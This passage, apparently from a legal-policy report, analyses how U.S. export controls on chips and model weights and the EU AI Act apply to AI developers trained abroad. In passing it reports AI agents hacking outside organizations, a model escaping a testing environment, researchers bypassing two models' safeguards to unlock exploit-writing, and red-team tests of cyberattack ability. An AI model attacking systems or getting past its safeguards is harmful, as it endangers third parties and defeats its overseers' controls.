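The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the data center's customers are. BIS says it chose these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

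Stan reports that exporters must file monthly reports to use the exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Malaysia under this reporting requirement, while a Malaysian competitor that serves only Malaysian hospitals needs BIS's permission for each new delivery. The commercial effect was quick. SemiAnalysis says that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks paused related loans. It counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, though this is one firm's figure and some of the delayed business may return once BIS starts granting licenses.

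A license requirement for the whole country helps BIS because it depends much less on what the supplier knew. Under section 744.24, BIS has to show that the supplier knew about the Chinese customer, whereas under the country requirement it only has to show that advanced chips went to Malaysia without a license and that no exemption applied.

### Applying the rule to the two cases

The remote access rule covers the Malaysian case. To perform 10^25 operations in three months at 40 percent of peak speed, the Chinese developer would need about 3,250 H100s, more than four times the limit. Because the operator knows who the customer is, it needs a license to order new chips for the work or to use chips it already has. If the rental began before the rule, the February deadline applies. The developer could respond by renting fewer chips than the limit and taking more than a year to finish the run,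 or by dividing the work among several unrelated operators.

The French developer can do the same run, or one a hundred times larger, without a license. France is not one of the five countries, the developer has no Chinese parent, and it isn't supplying computing power to anyone who does. The license requirement doesn't depend on the harm its model might cause. The developer would need a license to give a Chinese partner access to 800 of its H100s, even to run a harmless translation program.

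### What a rule on dangerous training would need

BIS could begin by removing the customer test. A new end-use control might require a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips when the party doing so knows that someone will use them to train a model with more than a set number of operations, anywhere and for anyone. Section 744.24 already contains much of what such a rule would need. The threshold could be 10^26 operations, the level above which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers in the United States to report on their models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

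Data center operators could apply such a rule to most customers with simple arithmetic. To perform 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed, a developer needs about 29,000 H100s. An operator can rule out any customer that rents far fewer chips over that period, without inspecting its code. For the few customers that rent enough, the operator would have to find out whether they were training one large model, training many small ones or serving users. It could ask them, but it is unclear how far anyone could check their answers.

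Chip sellers would find it harder to know how their chips will be used. When Nvidia's distributor sells 50,000 GPUs to a developer, it can ask what they are for. When it sells them to a general cloud company, neither knows who will rent them in two years. But both may be aware of a high probability that some customer will do a very large training run, which counts as knowledge under the EAR. BIS would have to either require a license for almost every large sale in the world, which would bring back much of the AI Diffusion Rule, or let sellers rely on a promise from the buyer. The promise would be easier for everyone and would move most of the duty onto the buyer.

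In the French case, the buyer, the operator and the developer are the same company, so there is no doubt about what it knows. It is harder to identify a transaction, because the chips are already installed and the developer has always used them for training. BIS would have to write the rule so that going from a training run below the threshold to one above it counted as a change of end use, and therefore as a transfer. That would extend the idea behind section 744.24, since in the Malaysian case a new customer at least gains access to the chips.

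A compute threshold would also miss some of the models that people worry about most. The 2023 order set a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, because a small specialized model might be dangerous. About 30 H100s could do that much work in 100 days. A license requirement at that level for all models would cover university laboratories and thousands of ordinary companies. A developer can also download a model whose weights are public and train it further on hazardous material with very few additional operations. BIS would have to decide whether to count the operations someone else used to train the original model.

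BIS could instead define the end use by what the model will be able to do. It could start from section 744.4 of the EAR, which requires a license for any destination if the supplier knows that an item will be used to design or make chemical or biological weapons. The French developer, however, is making a general model rather than a weapon, and knowing that some unknown user might misuse the model is different from knowing that someone will. BIS could write a broader definition that covers training a model able to give an amateur substantial help with a pathogen.

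A capability test is hard for chip suppliers to apply because they have to decide about a license before shipment. Developers usually learn what a model can do by testing it during and after training, possibly years later. Suppliers would therefore need an outside signal. BIS could notify them individually that sales to a certain developer need a license, or it could put the developer on the Entity List, which it can do without a new end-use rule. Suppliers already check that list, so a listing would add very little to their work. But it would come late, because BIS would be judging a developer that had already shown what it was building.

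License conditions could deal with the timing better, because they can impose duties that continue after delivery. The United States already uses several such conditions in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The Federal Register text requires screening for unauthorized remote users and testing of every shipment by an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States. It also caps sales of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to American customers. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a program in which BIS approves trusted data centers in advance, so that suppliers can ship to them without a separate license each time.

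A safety condition could follow the same pattern. In return for chips, an operator might agree to report any training run above 10^25 operations, to let outside experts test the model before training continued past a certain point, and to keep the weights secure. Breaking the agreement would violate the EAR. This requires much less guesswork from chip sellers than an end-use control does, since the operator makes the commitments. It requires more from BIS, which would need staff who could judge the test results.

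BIS can attach conditions only where it requires a license. It could write safety conditions for Malaysia now, since almost every non-American buyer there needs a license. For France, it would first have to create a license requirement for chips going to an ally. Even then, the conditions would bind the French developer only from its next order of chips, and it might have finished training the model by then.

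## Controls on the trained model: weights and access

Once the French developer has finished training a model, a license requirement on chips can only affect its next one, but BIS could still try to control the finished model. A developer can share a model by handing over the weights, which lets whoever has them run and modify it without permission. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send prompts and receive replies. The United States has tried to control both weights and access. BIS wrote a rule on weights that covered foreign developers but never enforced it. The Commerce Department restricted access to two American models in a letter to their developer, and the models were offline within days.

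### Weights as the product of a foreign factory

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, covering the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that the agency chose weights over other parts of a model because rivals can often copy a model's design and code, but need thousands of chips and several months to produce their own weights. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safeguards more easily.

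BIS set the threshold for controlling model weights at 10^26 training operations because it thought a lower one would be useless. Weights of models trained with less computation were already on servers around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models. BIS expected the next generation of models to make it much easier for people without expertise to make weapons and carry out cyberattacks.

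The total covered pre-training and all later training, including fine-tuning. BIS also tried to stop developers from avoiding the threshold by training a small model on a large model's answers. If more than 10 percent of the operations went on unpublished data that a single other model had generated, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were secret, the developer also had to count the operations used to train it. A French company that had bought such data from an American competitor would have had no way of knowing how many operations the competitor had used to train its model.

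For weights trained abroad, BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), which treated the data center as a factory and the GPUs as "major components" of it. Weights were subject to the EAR if a data center outside the United States produced them on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. This added a step to BIS's reasoning about chips. A chip made in a Taiwanese factory with American technology is subject to U.S. law, and under this rule so was a large model that a French company trained on it. According to BIS, the weights stayed subject to the EAR even if the company later trained them further on chips that were not.

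BIS required a license to send these weights anywhere in the world but exempted most transactions among allies. The exemption list had 18 allied countries and territories, including France. If an end user was headquartered outside those places and the United States, BIS would review the license application with a presumption of denial.

| What the French developer does with its weights | What the rule would have required |
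|---|---|
| Runs the model in France and sells access over the internet | Nothing |
| Sends the weights to a German company in Germany | No license, because of the exception |
| Stores a copy in its own data center in Brazil | No license, if the site meets set security standards |
| Sends the weights to a Brazilian or Chinese company | A license, with a presumption of denial |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Nothing |

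So the rule would not have stopped the French developer from training a dangerous model or using it. It also left the developer free to publish the weights, probably the worst thing it could do with them, since nobody could then take them back. BIS reasoned that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now".

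The rule would have done more in the Malaysian case. A Chinese developer that trained a model of this size in Malaysia and downloaded the weights to Shanghai would have been reexporting them, and BIS would have reviewed any license application with a presumption of denial. Since renting chips was not restricted at the time, this would have been the main American obstacle. The rule would have been hard to enforce, though, because weights can be sent over the internet without going through customs. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under forty minutes.

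BIS also attached a training condition to chip sales. To buy advanced chips under the exception, a French company would have had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent them out for training a 4E091 model to anyone located or headquartered outside the exempt countries. The seller would have had to file the certificate with BIS once the buyer's chips reached 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. A Brazilian developer would therefore have needed BIS's approval to train a 4E091 model in a French data center, whatever the model was for.

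### What remains without ECCN 4E091

BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The entry for weights stayed in the regulations, unenforced, until the remote access rule removed it in November 2026.

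BIS therefore still has jurisdiction over the French developer's GPUs but no longer has a rule written for the model trained on them. BIS might argue that the Entity List versions of the foreign direct product rule cover weights, since those versions apply to any type of product and BIS has already treated a data center as a plant. That argument would be new and would only help against companies on the list.

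Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points to another option, ECCN 0Y521, a category for items that BIS wants to control before classifying them permanently. BIS could use it after deciding which technical features make a model dangerous. A 0Y521 entry would apply to American models immediately. For models trained abroad, BIS would probably also have to write a new version of the foreign direct product rule.

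BIS could act quickly. ECCN 4E091 took effect on January 13, 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register, and BIS took no public comments beforehand because ECRA does not require it to. Deciding which models to cover would be harder.

### The erosion of the 10^26 threshold

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of them advanced the frontier. If BIS had enforced ECCN 4E091, it would probably have missed most of that year's models from one of the world's leading developers. Kaplan may not have counted operations exactly as BIS did, since BIS sometimes included the compute behind synthetic data, but a control that depends on this kind of accounting is already flawed.

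BIS had justified the threshold by saying that more compute means better performance "given a fixed model architecture", but developers change both the architecture and the training methods. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year (an invented figure), an ability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and a model trained with that much compute would fall below the threshold. BIS could lower the threshold to 10^25, but about 2,900 H100s can do that much work in 100 days, so it would have to deal with far more companies, and it would need to lower the figure again before long.

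BIS had designed the threshold so that it could rise as open models improved but never drop below 10^26 operations. The rule excluded any closed model that was no more capable than the best published one, on the theory that nobody would bother to steal it. BIS measured this by the number of operations a developer would need to match the best published model using the most efficient published methods. To give companies certainty, it specified that this number should not fall as algorithms improved.

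Open models have improved a good deal since then. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to release the weights by July 27. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the British and American governments' AI testing bodies compared Kimi K3's hacking abilities with those of leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the leading American models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

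In a separate test on 41 recent software flaws, the best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on about twenty, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the gap reflects what those models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Its weights are public, so anyone who can afford the hardware can run it without being affected by any license requirement on weights.

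An open model would also have loosened the control on closed ones. Under the exclusion, a French developer could have sent a closed model to any company in Brazil if it was no more capable overall than the best published one. BIS measured this by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which mostly test general ability. The exclusion could therefore have covered a model that was mediocre at mathematics and programming but unusually good at designing pathogens.

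The rule also let developers train published weights further without bringing the result under the control, as long as the extra training took no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a higher figure if the best open model had required much more compute. About 7,300 H100s can perform 2.5 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Developers usually need far less compute to teach a capable model a new subject.

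### The letters of June 2026

In June 2026 the U.S. government restricted two AI models without using a compute threshold or any published rule. The EAR allow BIS to tell a particular company, privately and in writing, that it needs a license for certain transactions. Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed one requiring Anthropic to get a license to export, reexport or transfer its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, or to release either to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

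According to the public reporting that Mayer Brown summarizes, an American company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. The bypass reportedly gave access to the models' full ability to find unknown software flaws and write working exploits. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning.

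The letter went much further than the Diffusion Rule. In 2025, BIS had expressly chosen not to control API access, had exempted transactions among 18 allies, and had exempted regular employees of American and allied companies. The letter covered access and applied to foreigners of every nationality.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the requirement for Mythos 5 but mentioned no exemptions for Fable 5. Anthropic said the government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. OpenAI limited its next release to a small group of partners at the government's request, though no order required it. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto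 AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

Lutnick's first letter relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when an item might go to military-intelligence users or uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that models with these hacking abilities could plausibly interest foreign intelligence services. But section 744.22 does not obviously support a license requirement that also covered a Canadian accountant. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

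### Whether a reply to a prompt is an export

Both provisions also depend on the assumption that Anthropic exports something when it lets a foreigner use a model. Whether it does is the main legal dispute about the letter. A user in Canada who asks Fable 5 a question receives text but never sees the model's code or its weights, which stay on servers that Anthropic controls.

Under the EAR, a company exports technology or source code when it "releases" it to a foreign person, even inside the United States. Lawyers call a release inside the United States a deemed export, because the regulations treat it as an export to that person's country. If Anthropic gave a foreign engineer the weights, that would probably be a release. But the Harvard Law Review essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that neither briefly seeing an item nor having potential access to technology is necessarily a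 release. BIS's old advisory opinions on cloud computing, including one from 2011 that Mayer Brown cites, support the same reading.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce much of what a model can do, selling answers gradually transfers the model. This argument also connects access to foreign training, because an American ban on access would deprive foreign developers of some of their training data.

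The essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code, the form it runs. Engineers can work backward from object code with a lot of effort, yet the EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's reply should not count as a release just because it can be used for distillation. The comparison is weaker for users abroad, since sending object code out of the country is an export, but a Canadian user of Fable 5 does not receive the model's object code.

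Distillation is also a weak reason to ban every foreign subscriber. It takes a very large number of questions, so a developer can look for the accounts that ask them. A letter limited to accounts that seem to be copying the model would have had a stronger basis.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has also suggested that a particular reply could itself be controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item. If a model explained in detail how to build a controlled chipmaking machine, its reply might qualify, and the user would clearly have received it. The letter didn't rely on this theory. It named the two models but no controlled items that their answers would help someone make. A company would also find it almost impossible to classify millions of replies a day before sending them.

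Anthropic could have argued that the EAR do not apply to published information. A good response is that the company never published its weights and that customers accept terms limiting what they can do. But the argument still creates a difficulty for the government. If each of Fable 5's replies released the model's technology, Anthropic had already been releasing it to anyone who signed up, which looks a lot like publication. If the replies released nothing, they did not need a license.

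BIS's remote access rule, written five months later, made the government's position a little harder to defend because it did not treat a customer's login as an export. The House's remote access bill is also evidence against that position, since it would give BIS authority that the letter assumed it already had. That evidence is fairly weak, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that an agency already has.

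The government could have used legal authority outside the EAR. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia, issued under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), already cover some cloud services. But IEEPA exempts "informational materials" from such controls, and the text a model produces may fall within that exemption.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, took the dispute to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Legion is an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model. It asked the court to cancel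 the letter and block its enforcement, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA and that Fable 5 and its replies are informational materials.

Legion's main argument, that the department had no power to issue the letter, is a sensible one. ECRA exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so arguing that the department followed a poor procedure would be much harder.

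The case appears to have no published ruling as of early December 2026. Once Anthropic had restored the models, Legion had most of what it had asked for, and the government could argue that there was nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the department might send a similar letter again, which courts sometimes accept as a reason to continue a case. Until a court rules, companies have to decide whether to obey a letter that may be unlawful, and most will probably obey because the penalties for wrongly refusing are severe.

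### Sending the same letter to France

Lutnick's June letter worked quickly, even though its legal basis was doubtful, because Anthropic is in the United States. Its executives, staff and bank accounts are within easy reach of American courts, and it controlled the servers on which the models ran, so it could withdraw a model worldwide. The letter would have achieved very little if Anthropic had already published the weights.

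To send the same letter to the French developer, the Commerce Department would first need an item subject to the EAR, and weights trained in France probably do not qualify now that ECCN 4E091 has been removed. Even if the entry were restored, the developer could copy the weights to a customer in Brazil without sending them through American territory or using an American service, and BIS might never find out. The Diffusion Rule was written for this kind of company, so BIS would have depended on foreign developers to report their own exports and apply for their own licenses.

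If the French developer keeps a copy of its weights in an American cloud company's data center in Virginia, that copy is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. BIS could order the cloud company not to send it abroad. The order would interrupt service for some customers, but the developer would still have the original in France.

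## Rules triggered by selling a model trained abroad

A government that has no claim over a developer's chips or weights can still set conditions for selling the finished model on its own territory. Japanese carmakers build cars to European crash standards so they can sell them in Europe. Some conditions concern how the product was made. A 1989 American law, for example, generally bars imports of shrimp from countries whose boats catch them without protecting sea turtles, although the shrimp are no different.

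The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets both kinds of condition for AI models. Legislators adopted it mainly under the EU's power to make uniform rules for its internal market, so it applies to foreign developers because they sell there, regardless of whose chips they used.

### Who counts as a seller

*Article 2*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently do a wide range of tasks. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. In its guidelines, the European Commission, the EU's executive, counts selling access through an API, building the model into a chatbot, and uploading the weights to a public repository. A developer in Texas or Hangzhou can therefore place a model on the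 EU market without an office, an employee or a server in Europe.

The Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". A model gets this status if evaluations show "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has them (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Article 51 presumes such capabilities when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in BIS's abandoned rule on model weights. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the deadline can arrive while the model is still training abroad.

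The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, taking into account factors such as how many European businesses use it. This makes the EU's threshold more flexible than BIS's was. Caputo still expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, has limited resources and needs some cutoff for choosing which models to examine.

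### What the duties require of the training

| Duty | Models it covers | Open-source models without systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | Exempt |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content (Article 53) | All general-purpose models | Covered |
| Representative in the EU (Article 54) | Models from providers outside the EU | Exempt |
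| Testing, risk assessment, incident reports and security (Article 55) | Models with systemic risk | Not covered |

No provider needs permission to start training, and the Act does not ban models above any level of ability. The duties affect training mostly because developers have to prepare for them. *Article 53*, on the European Commission's website, requires documentation of the training and testing process, and an annex also requires the number of operations, the training time and the energy used. A Japanese developer that trains a model in 2026 and decides a year later to sell it in Germany will need those records. So any developer that might want European customers has a reason to keep them from the start.

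For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* requires adversarial testing, or deliberately trying to make the model do harm. Providers must also assess and mitigate risks from the model's development as well as its sale and use. The security duty covers the model and, as the testing company Nemko Digital notes, its physical infrastructure. A developer that trains such a model in a Texas data center must therefore secure that data center to sell the model in Paris. A developer can do much of the testing and paperwork after training, but it can't protect weights that someone has already stolen.

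Article 54 requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before it enters the market. The representative keeps the documentation and deals with the AI Office. The Act's fines fall on the provider, however, so the representative is mainly a point of contact for the Commission.

### Copyright and copying done elsewhere

The Act's copyright rules reach furthest into foreign conduct. EU law lets companies copy works to mine them for data unless the rightsholders have opted out. Article 53 requires every provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including these opt-outs. *Recital 106* adds that this duty applies wherever the copying took place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU from lower standards elsewhere.

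Suppose a developer copies a French newspaper's archive in Singapore, where the law has a broad exception for data analysis and no opt-out. The law firm Freshfields reads the Act as suggesting that if the developer sells the model in the EU, it must still respect the newspaper's opt-out. But copyright is territorial, so French copyright law doesn't govern copying in Singapore. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) identifies this conflict as the central issue. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, and Article 53 mentions only compliance with EU copyright law, which the copying in Singapore may not have broken.

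The Commission's best answer is probably that Article 53 names the opt-outs expressly, and they would mean little if developers could avoid them by copying elsewhere. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* points out that the recital ties its worldwide scope to the duty to have a policy. On that reading, a developer that ignored the opt-out would break the AI Act without infringing French copyright. The developer might not get caught, since under Recital 108 the AI Office is not supposed to check the training data work by work.

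### What the Commission can do to a provider abroad

The duties for new models began in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers. The AI Office can first demand documents and information, then evaluate the model. Finally, under *Article 93* (the Commission's online text), the Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict sales, or withdraw or recall the model.

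The EU can also impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum as 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. A developer with turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15 percent of that.

The Commission would need a foreign court's help to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and American courts generally refuse to enforce other governments' penalties. Its officials also can't search a data center in Texas. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July without changing the duties on general-purpose models, gives the AI Office new inspection powers over certain AI systems, but only at premises in the EU.

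The strongest threat is exclusion from the European market. A provider that runs its model on its own servers can cut off European customers quickly, and will lose their revenue if it does. Exclusion works badly against published weights. Moonshot probably used more than 10^25 operations to train Kimi K3. If so, the open-source exemptions don't apply, and the company needs a representative and an Article 55 risk assessment. If Moonshot ignored the Commission, officials could press European websites to stop hosting the files, but nobody could recall copies already downloaded.

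### Enforcement up to December 2026

So far the Commission has relied on dialogues and requests for information. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

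The AI Office headed these letters "Simple request for information". The July amendments use the same term in rules for AI systems, under which a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely. It is unclear whether model providers may also decline, because according to Lawfare they can be fined for not responding to a request for information.

The letters followed several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organizations, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on July 31, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On September 11 a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

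In November the Commission sent both companies more questions about the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from that month urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. The signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' self-declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as compute.

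By early December the Commission had announced no evaluation, restriction or fine under these rules. Staffing may be part of the reason, since the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

### Models that the Act misses

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks from development. One way to reconcile the two is to hold a provider responsible for development risks only if it goes on to sell the model in the EU. A model that did harm during testing and never reached a customer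 would then be outside the Act, however dangerous it was.

The Act can also cover internal use. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model used purely for internal processes is exempt if those processes are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. So the French developer probably could not escape the Act by reserving such a model for its own staff in France. The Act would not apply to a Japanese developer that used the same model only in Japan, because it would have put nothing on the market or into service in the EU.

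Developers can also choose to stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU its new models that handle both images and text, blaming unpredictable regulation, and its 2025 license for Llama 4 denied EU-based companies the right to use such models. The Commission's guidelines cover the case where a developer clearly excludes the EU but a European company builds the model into a product anyway. That company then takes on the provider's duties.

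Further training leaves a larger gap in the rules. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The guidelines suggest a threshold: the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Training an open model further on hazardous biological data would usually take far less.

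### American objections and the EU's reply

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the United States would not accept foreign governments tightening rules on American technology companies. That August, President Trump threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. He didn't single out the AI Act, but his threat used American control over chips as leverage against European control over market access.

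Company objections have been narrower. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the Commission's voluntary code of practice, which providers can follow to show compliance, saying the code went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach.

The Commission answered Trump that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its own territory. This is a good reply for most of the Act, because the same duties apply to European developers such as Mistral and nobody has to sell in Europe. The EU also doesn't claim authority over a model just because its use abroad might harm Europeans, as it might under the "effects doctrine", which covers foreign conduct that causes harm at home. The reply is weaker for recital 106, because copying in Singapore is not economic activity in the EU, and the EU regulates it only because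 the model is later sold there.

### Customers and hardware

Market rules apply to developers who want customers, while chip rules apply to those who need hardware. Some developers are subject to both, but others may be subject to only one.

| Developer | EU duties as a provider? | U.S. license needed for the computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| French, trains on its own Nvidia chips in France and sells in the EU | Yes | No |
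| Chinese, rents 3,250 H100s in Malaysia and sells only in China | No | Yes, by the data center |
| Chinese, trains on Huawei chips in China and sells access in Germany | Yes | BIS warns of violations but has little leverage |
| Japanese, trains on its own Nvidia chips in Japan and uses the model only there | No | No |

A developer needs customers for longer than it needs any one shipment of chips, so the EU can threaten the French developer's income for as long as it sells the model. Market rules also spread to other countries, because a developer normally pays for one large training run and sells the same model everywhere. If it leaves an archive out of the training data to satisfy the EU, its customers in Brazil also get a model trained without that archive. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this kind of spread the "Brussels effect". Not every duty spreads this way, since a developer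 could test a model thoroughly for Europe and sell an earlier version elsewhere without the tests.

The weakness of market rules is that they take effect only when a model is sold, after it has been trained. The EU's power over a foreign developer depends on that sale, and a military laboratory or a company that wants a model for its own research may never sell it. A license requirement can stop a training run before it starts, at least where the developer still needs chips.

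In the French case, EU law applies on the EU's own territory, and the Commission can do much more than BIS. It could demand the developer's records, test the model and have it withdrawn from sale, and the French authorities could help. But the Act seems to give the Commission no power to stop the training run.

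## Whether statute and international law support such rules

The EU's rules on models need little legal defense, because they apply to sales on EU territory. BIS's chip rules need more, because they can tell a Malaysian company what it may do with a server in Malaysia. BIS needs an act of Congress authorizing such rules, and other governments may object that international law doesn't allow the United States to claim that jurisdiction. American courts will enforce the act of Congress and use international law mainly to help interpret it.

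### What Congress authorized

ECRA, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, by Americans or foreigners, of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Congress wrote the statute's broad definition of an in-country transfer, so BIS did not invent the idea that taking on a new tenant can amount to a "transfer".

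Congress gave BIS much less power over activities than over items. BIS can regulate only the activities of U.S. persons, and only those connected with a short list of things, including missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and foreign military or intelligence services. It therefore cannot simply forbid a French company to train a model. It has to find a transfer of a controlled item, which is why its rules on training all regulate chips or weights.

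Congress did not say when an item is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". ECRA defines a controlled item as one subject to U.S. jurisdiction under the same part of the statute, which is circular. BIS reads the phrase to include foreign goods that fall under the FDPR. Teter reads it as a limit that lets BIS control only items over which the United States already had jurisdiction.

The history of the export rules supports BIS. The export statute of 1979 used much the same phrase, and the Commerce Department ran an early version of the FDPR under that statute for decades. In 2018 Congress also kept the existing regulations in force until BIS changed them. But the rule Congress kept was the narrow Cold War version, and BIS wrote the Huawei and AI versions later.

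Much of the policy Congress set out in section 4811 of the U.S. Code also favors restraint. Under that policy, BIS should use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and only as far as necessary. It should focus them on "core technologies" that could pose a serious threat to national security. Congress considered controls most effective when several countries apply them together, and it wanted unilateral ones limited to protecting "specific United States national security and foreign policy interests." Another provision directs the President to seek other governments' cooperation.

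A safety rule aimed at the French developer would fit poorly with parts of this policy because it would be a unilateral control on an ally. Other parts support such a rule. The purposes Congress listed include preventing the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction and carrying out U.S. foreign policy, and the second could cover almost anything. Congress added that BIS may use its authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the policy. Read literally, this would require every control to serve American competitiveness and allied cooperation as well as security. A court would probably struggle to hold BIS to that, because some of the objectives conflict.

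### How courts read statutes that apply abroad

American courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York for fraud. The Supreme Court held that the securities statute did not cover their purchases, because Congress had given no clear sign that it should.

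The Court turned this into a two-step test in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016). A judge first looks for a clear, affirmative indication that the provision applies abroad. If there is none, the judge identifies the provision's main concern and asks whether the conduct relevant to it took place in the United States.

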